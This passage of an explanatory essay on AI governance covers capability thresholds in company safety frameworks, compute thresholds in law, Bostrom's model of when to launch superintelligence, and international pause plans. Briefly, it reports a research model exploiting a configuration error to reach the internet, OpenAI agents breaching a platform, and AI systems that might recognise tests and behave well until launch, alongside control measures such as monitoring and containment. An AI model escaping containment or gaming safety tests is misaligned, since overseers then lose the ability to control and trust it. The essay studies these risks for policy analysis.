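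Anthropic may also have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". The cut-off is 2, so whether it has been reached depends on which months are used as the baseline. Zvi reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

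After crossing the threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out the monitoring and alignment checks in its safety roadmap, along with ambitious security research, but development does not pause automatically. If it redacts a risk report heavily, an outside reviewer must see the full version. It promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case that its models are safe and Anthropic has yet to match them. Several companies are close together and none can make that case convincingly, so neither condition is likely to be met soon. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering a policy change to keep people in control of how it develops frontier models.

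OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same danger. The table uses the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company and level | What AI must do | What the company does then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its researchers, or double the pace of progress | Monitoring, security research, alignment tests, outside review |
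| OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or deliver a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with the past | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
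| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

A company whose rate of progress had doubled would have met Anthropic's threshold but would be less than halfway to OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI attaches the harsher consequence to this more distant threshold. DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially", so it has a good deal of room to decide whether its threshold has been met.

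### What happened when OpenAI reached "Critical"

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also work during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

The first case was in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then still in development, might have Critical abilities. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, kept its largest planned run on hold, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as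 much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it later that month. The threshold changed what the company did when it only suspected that the model had crossed it, though the delay lasted only weeks.

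Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, safeguards also change as a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that training no longer has live internet access and that a central "control room" can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Once staff start using a model, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and company code, so OpenAI depends more on alignment and live monitoring. At public release, misuse by customers becomes a main concern.

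These stages are easier to observe than capabilities, because everyone knows whether a model has been released. But the early stages can still be dangerous. On 20 September, a research model still in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. A week after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

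### Compute thresholds and government access

Governments have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI keeps a separate document for such laws, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, because the company's own thresholds do not depend on compute.

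Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would do 2 × 10^20 operations a second in total. It would reach the European threshold in 14 hours, the Californian one in six days, and 10^27 operations in 58 days.

Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and it gets worse as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a developer could use about 10^24 operations to match a model that took 10^25 two years earlier, and so stay well below the threshold. The law lets the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it, but officials have to keep up with the improvements in algorithms.

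The United States has no published federal threshold of this kind. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

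It is the most forceful rule described here, since no company's own policy has taken a model off the market. But a developer cannot prepare for a threshold it doesn't know, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

*Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, combines compute with a count of how many of three properties a system is strong in. The properties are autonomy (acting in many steps without much oversight), generality (doing and learning tasks nobody trained it for) and intelligence (matching human experts at what it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks).

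| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audit |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Approved numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety plan | Formal proof that people can control the system |
| 4 | Any, if it exceeds 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

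A late-2026 agent that can spend a day on a software project without help is strong in autonomy, because it completes many steps unsupervised. It is also strong in generality, because the institute already counted GPT-4 as general in 2025. If it matches experts across a broad range of tasks, as the institute judged that OpenAI's o3 did, it is strong in intelligence too and falls in tier 3. That is one tier above o3, which the institute did not count as autonomous. If the agent's developer had trained it for 90 days on the cluster described above, training would have used about 1.6 × 10^27 operations, and tier 4 would prohibit the agent until states agreed to lift the cap.

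The count is easy to apply but crude. The institute lists MuZero, a program that learns board and video games, as both general and intelligent, so it falls in tier 2 with o3 despite being far less dangerous. Tier 3 also has a requirement that developers cannot yet meet. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, which sets out the same three-part idea, acknowledges that formal proofs now work only for quite short programs and simple properties. Until that changes, the requirement effectively bans deploying AGI. The institute may not object to that, since it argues that controllable tools can deliver almost all the benefits.

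### When "AGI" was a term in a contract

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology once excluded AGI, so OpenAI's board could have denied its largest investor access to a model by declaring that the model was AGI. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits for early investors. This threshold is measurable, but it reflects commercial success more than intelligence.

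In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models to 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were still to end once the panel verified AGI, but in April 2026 the companies dropped that condition. The payments now run to 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what the technology achieves.

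### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Under their own policies, AI companies decide for themselves what happens when a model crosses a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the leadership may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer decide, but the board and a separate trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky.

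The obvious remedy is outside review. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But reviewers have been in a weak position. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. In its later assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up, METR had the right to disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much was withheld.

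OpenAI has gone further by giving four outside evaluators access to unfinished models, source code, training data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train. This should make it harder to overlook a crossed threshold, but it does not let the evaluators stop a training run. OpenAI acknowledges that the work also supports a commitment it made under a White House accord.

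Evaluators also can't fix rules that developers can loosen when competitors don't follow them. Since 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. To address this, OpenAI proposed limits on 30 November 2026 that all developers would share. No developer would build more powerful systems until it had shown that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

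OpenAI suggests locating the limit with tests such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model typically gives the next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and a lower figure is better. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, provided that everyone uses the same text and nobody has trained on it. But a model can become much more capable through reinforcement learning, or by reasoning for longer, without predicting text any better. A developer could then stay within the limit while its models became harder to control. The other tests, which OpenAI has yet to settle with its rivals, would therefore matter at least as much.

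## How long a pause between AGI and superintelligence would be worth it?

A threshold rule can halt development until a system is safe enough, but in the meantime people keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long a delay would be worthwhile, counting both these deaths and the harm an unsafe system could cause.

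He declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely. His models need only a "launch", when somebody deploys a system that will either kill everyone or make people far healthier. The pause he considers comes after such a system is built but before anyone fully scales it up or releases it widely.

The results depend on whose interests count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and considers only people alive today. On this view, human extinction is bad because of what eight billion people would lose, and the generations who would never be born add nothing to the loss. Most earlier work took an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might ever live.

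### Launching now or never

In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

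(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97.1%

For the general case, let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, so here m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. Launching is then better when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit is 33.3 per cent at the same quality of life and 66.7 per cent at twice the quality.

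The figure of 1,400 years applies only if everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got it and the rest gained nothing, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would fall to 77 per cent. Those who gained nothing would have no reason to accept any risk.

### Choosing the moment

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe, P, falls at a continuous rate k. Then k is 0.693 if the risk falls by 50 per cent a year, and 2.303 if it falls by 90 per cent.

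Waiting slightly longer has one cost and two benefits. People die before the launch at the rate m0, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − P at the long life. In return, the risk falls at the rate kP, and people live a little more ordinary life, which is worth m1 when measured as a share of the long one. The best moment to launch is when the cost equals the benefits:

m0 × (1 − P) = kP + m1

P = (m0 − m1) ÷ (k + m0)

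Bostrom gets the same condition in an appendix by finding when expected life-years are highest, and writes it as a waiting time. If the risk starts at P0, then

t = (1 ÷ k) × ln[P0 × (m0 + k) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

If this is zero or negative, launching at once is best. The formula gives the following waits for a starting risk of 20 per cent. All the rates are Bostrom's except 25 per cent, which gives nearly the longest possible wait.

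| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 25% | 7.8% | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months |

Waiting is not worthwhile if safety research cuts the remaining risk by less than about 9 per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, for example, the first year lowers the risk from 20 to 19.8 per cent, but the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year. At 90 per cent a year, only 2 percentage points of risk are left after the first year, so there is little reason to wait much longer.

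A person in the 50 per cent row has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the long life if the launch happens immediately. Waiting 2.6 years brings a 6 per cent chance of dying first but cuts the launch risk to 3.4 per cent, so the overall chance rises to about 91 per cent.

A long wait is best only if the starting risk is high and progress is slow. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives a wait of 31.4 years. The published table has 14.3, an error that a reader found by rerunning the model. The remaining wait shrinks as the risk falls, so if the best wait is three years today, it will be two years next year. The same reader had worried that it would still be three, and that nobody would ever launch.

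### How firm are the numbers?

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. He discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, makes life after the launch twice as good, and values each extra year of life less than the one before, which makes people more cautious about risking their lives. Each column in the table includes the changes from the columns to its left.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Basic model | Discounting | Better life | Caution |
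|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 50% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

The waits differ little when safety research is fast, but they can differ by decades when it is slow. Discounting at 3 per cent is enough by itself to lower the limit in the now-or-never choice from 97 per cent to 44 per cent, because it makes the distant centuries of a long life nearly worthless today.

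The best time to launch also differs from person to person. With a 20 per cent risk that halves every year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about eight months, and someone with 60 years left about 3.2 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. That priority would favour a later launch if a life is complete at about 70, because the young would then have the most to lose. He rejects that idea because he suspects that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

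### Before and after AGI exists

In the model so far, risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom's fuller model has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI could be deployed, and phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. He expects the length of phase 1 to depend mostly on technical difficulty and competition, but thinks company leaders or governments might have a real choice about phase 2.

He also expects safety research to go fastest at the start of phase 2. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on stronger ones. Afterwards they can test the actual system under controlled conditions, and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Progress then slows because the easiest improvements come first. Bostrom divides phase 2 into four subphases. The last column of the table is calculated from his rates, assuming the risk is 20 per cent when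 AGI arrives.

| Subphase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% (10% in half of the scenarios) | 8.1% |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

If AGI were available today with a 20 per cent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, the combined length of phases 2a and 2b. With a 5 per cent risk it would be 3.6 months, the length of 2a, and with an 80 per cent risk it would be 6.3 years, ending when 2c does. The best pauses end at these boundaries because progress suddenly slows there and further waiting stops being worthwhile. These results support pausing for as long as safety research is going unusually well, but they are not evidence that this would last 1.3 years. Even after the best pause, the launch would have about a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

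The best pause is shorter if researchers have made progress during phase 1. Suppose launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk, AGI is ten years away, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. In that case, the best pause after AGI arrives is only 3.6 months.

If people could also control the length of phase 1, they would often do best to shorten it. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, when AGI is five years away and launching now would carry a 20 per cent risk, the best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

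The best length of pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. If nearly-AGI systems helped people make bioweapons, or set off a war, and the death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause with a 20 per cent starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If anti-ageing drugs arrived without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during the pause. With a 50 per cent starting risk, the best pause would then grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines must go through years of trials.

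One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such drugs are, although he models the progress of safety research in detail. This is a serious gap, since he accepts that merely foreseeing such a breakthrough could justify waiting decades. Bostrom replied that technical progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

### Testing before launch

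In practice nobody would know the starting risk, so Bostrom supposes it is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent when AGI arrives. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, and the chance of failing it equals the current risk.

By the first test, after about two months, the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the result matters:

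after a pass: 40% → 24%

after a failure: 40% → 64%

With tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance. In the scenario with AGI available today and slow progress in 2c, the best fixed date is 3.9 years away. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years if the starting risk was really 1 per cent and 8.9 years if it was really 99 per cent.

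However, tests do not always make the launch safer. In that scenario they reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent, but in the version with faster progress in 2c they raise it from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. This is because they bring the average launch forward by two years, and in the model, avoiding two years of ordinary deaths outweighs the extra danger.

The tests in the model are crude, and a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The model also assumes that systems do not game the tests. A real system might recognise a test and behave well until after the launch, in which case a run of passes would be much weaker evidence of safety. Bostrom also notes that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

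### Is the fast progress real?

Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, but he assumes the rates of 70 and 25 per cent without estimating them from data. AI agents have already corrected known faults in other models. However, those experiments measured scores on chosen problems, and nobody has measured a fall in the chance of catastrophe.

At moderate levels of risk, Bostrom's case for a pause depends on the burst. Without it, if risk fell by a steady 5 per cent a year, under the basic formula it would be best to launch immediately at any risk below 32 per cent. The best pause would therefore be zero with a starting risk of 20 per cent, and almost nine years with a starting risk of 50 per cent.

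The model also includes the danger from AI only at launch. An undeployed AGI might escape or be stolen, and one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access in September 2026 while still in training. Such risks make waiting more dangerous. Developers could avoid most of them by switching the system off, but then they couldn't study it, which is the main source of the rapid progress.

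### What happens if future generations count?

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the reader who found the error in the table also reran the basic model for people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Each person's life expectancy falls from 1,120 to about 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction when superintelligence is launched falls from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the wait is at least 28 years in every case Bostrom tabulated.

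Someone who cares only about humanity's survival can use the same formula with a different m0, namely the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If this is 0.1 per cent and m1 is zero, then

P = 0.001 ÷ (0.105 + 0.001) = 0.9%

Getting there from 20 per cent takes 29 years at the same rate of progress. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays could be worth it if they made extinction less likely.

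Oliver Habryka objected that the person-affecting view is so implausible that its implications are of little interest. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. He said that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible mixed view and is worth examining separately.

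That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but the reader's calculation suggests that even a modest concern for the future can lengthen the worthwhile pause from months to a decade, so a mixed view would probably not lead to Bostrom's answer. Habryka also points out that the paper drops its own qualification when it concludes that building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a fatal condition. A patient's children survive a failed surgery, but they might not survive a failed attempt at superintelligence.

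### Would people accept these trades?

Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The cautious version of his model matches this reluctance, because it values a life of 1,400 years at about 14 times one of 40 years, not 35 times. But without discounting, even a cautious person should accept a risk of up to 93 per cent in the now-or-never choice.

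A footnote in the paper allows P to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone dies. The reader who reran the model observed that, under this reading, its simplest version supports killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrifying, but anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to a 97 per cent chance that nobody survives.

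Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. He accepts that, if so, life expectancy alone can't settle when to launch.

Other critics object that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. Jan Kulveit, another participant in the discussion, mentions wanting one's children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom does consider family ties and argues that grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly cancel out young people who would hurry for their parents' sake. But his argument covers only relatives who are already alive. His model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

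The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar point from Kulveit by saying that one can work out what would be good for a patient without deciding who gets to choose. That is true, but someone still has to choose, and the people who build AI may be unusually keen to launch it. Häggström also calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers may still adopt.

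### When a pause goes wrong

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. One reason is that people can't set a launch date. They can only push for a pause, and the result may be very different from what they wanted.

A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. A national pause with an exemption for the armed forces would shift AI work towards weapons and away from public scrutiny. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might leap forward when the pause ended. A strict enforcement system could become oppressive, and a temporary pause could become permanent, especially if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer extending it a little longer.

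One critic replied that several of these describe failed pauses, since a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That is a fair point about the definition, but Bostrom is concerned with what a campaign for a pause would actually produce.

He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most. On his schedule, that might cover subphase 2a but not the year of useful work in 2b. Pausing for that year would require the leader's rivals to stop as well.

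## How could governments hold AI at one stage?

Three detailed plans describe how governments could make every developer stop together. Two would halt progress in general AI for decades. The third would let AI improve slowly until it matches the best human experts, then hold it there while researchers work on alignment.

### Two plans for a long halt

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, has three phases: safety, stability and flourishing. In the safety phase, national laws prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They ban AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the computers it runs on, and AI whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. They also limit how capable a general-purpose system may become. In the stability phase, countries set up international institutions so that rivalry between them does not weaken those laws.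 People build transformative AI only in the flourishing phase, when they know enough to keep it under control. The ban on AI that improves AI would be much more disruptive now than in 2024, because AI agents do a growing share of the research at leading companies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt all work that advances the frontier of general AI, but people could keep using today's systems. MIRI wants a complete halt because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and thinks the halt might have to last decades.

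The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require developers to declare runs above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, the 200,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach the 10^24 limit in 83 minutes, while 16 chips would need two years.

Inspectors would mainly need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, concludes that with serious effort states could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Better algorithms are harder to control, and they would weaken these limits as they do the compute thresholds in existing laws. MIRI therefore proposes restricting research as well as training, although research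 is harder to inspect than chips.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

The third plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a story about how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A and recommends it, whereas its earlier scenario, AI 2027, was a forecast. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments behave realistically and cheat when it benefits them.

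In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president offers China a deal. China shares the fear of losing control and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* has both countries declare their chips and pause training, then check that data centres only run existing models for customers, and later resume training in the open.

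Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can control the supply of new ones. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and the governments could use sales records to find most of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would move these chips to licensed sites, where each side's inspectors could monitor the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and add at most about 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

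Kokotajlo says the deal rests on four principles. The first is to buy time by banning rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI improves at roughly its historical pace. The second is total research transparency, under which developers publish what happens in their training data centres, including how they design, train and align their models, but customers' conversations stay private.

The third principle is to spread AI widely, so that no company or country has a monopoly. Kokotajlo expects this to follow largely from the first two, because rivals can catch up when progress is slow and methods are public. The fourth is to keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, each side should lose the computing power it has added since signing.

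### Slow growth, then a pause

In the early 2030s, companies resume training under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. Most of the improvement comes from larger computers, since better algorithms are easier to steal and harder to take back. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop at AI that matches top experts in nearly every profession.

The slowdown would not feel slow. The economy grows by about 85 per cent in 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. A citizens' dividend replaces their wages. Governments cap growth at one doubling a year, partly because unequal growth could start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, then after ten years the ratio between them would have changed by a factor of

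(2.5 ÷ 2)^10 = 9.3

At the start of the pause, safety depends on control. The AIs run in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and teams constantly test the defences. Alignment researchers then use better training data, redesigned training and interpretability to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every possible situation.

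Vast numbers of those AIs then do alignment research, some thinking 100 times as fast as people. Ideally they replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI whose behaviour people can prove things about. Around 2040, governments give fully aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected leaders continue to make policy. The AIs start an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, but Alexander describes that timing as a narrative convenience. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

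The pause in Plan A lasts about five years, far longer than the 1.3 years that was best at a 20 per cent risk in Bostrom's main model. But Bostrom argues for haste because people die while waiting. In Plan A, expert-level AI is already curing diseases during the pause, so fewer people would die than he assumed.

### Why the pause has to be reversible

The supply of chips keeps growing while AI is held at one stage, so a race that restarted late would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. Tom Davidson calculates how much faster in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The last column assumes that the explosion would have taken a year in 2030.

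| If the deal collapses in | Computing power, relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips cannot shorten every step, because some experiments take a week however many run at once. Ord's minimum generation time supports this objection, so the duration in the last row is probably too short. But even if the speed-up in 2040 were a tenth as large, the explosion would last six days, which leaves governments almost no time to respond.

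Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending an encrypted message to continue. Each country would keep only as much computing power in safe storage as it had before the deal.

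Davidson doubts that the threat would work and compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. Inspectors might have only days to notice a violation, and the cheating country could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring. It could also disable the shut-off mechanism or fly in troops to defend its data centres.

He worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat. The same fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks would keep a country from destroying the cheat's data centres, because it would then lose its own. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the cheat's data centres, and by then such factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because by 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only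 a tenth as much if both sides fell back on their stored chips.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would let AI make an irreversible decision when, according to the plan, people cannot yet fully trust it.

Davidson's main alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. That would leave fewer chips that could fuel rapid progress, and governments could add more later, whereas few would agree to scrap chips they already had. But software improvements leak more easily to secret projects. They may also produce models that reason in a form people cannot read, while larger models could keep reasoning in plain text. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up to the scenario, accepts that a version that limits computing power would be easier to enforce.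 Davidson isn't sure which route is safer but would start with the software one because it is easier to reverse.

### The alternatives and the odds

The scenario compares Plan A with four other courses the president could take. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises each in one line, and Kokotajlo explains them more fully.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time gained for safety |
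|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China to slow down, and verifies it | About ten years |
| B | Slows down somewhat and sabotages Chinese AI | More than under C, but with a risk of war |
| C | Uses up its lead over China on extra precautions | A few months |
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible | None |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut down development of new AI | As long as the agreement lasts |

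Plan S resembles MIRI's treaty. In the scenario's version, people keep using existing models. Kokotajlo thinks these would still transform society about as much as the internet did. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic but expects any such agreement to break down eventually. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The project therefore wants to use whatever time an agreement provides to solve alignment.

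The project puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates that even then there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. The chance that the world both adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is therefore between

0.05 × 0.85 = 4% and 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%

Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues.

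### Would the two countries agree, and on what?

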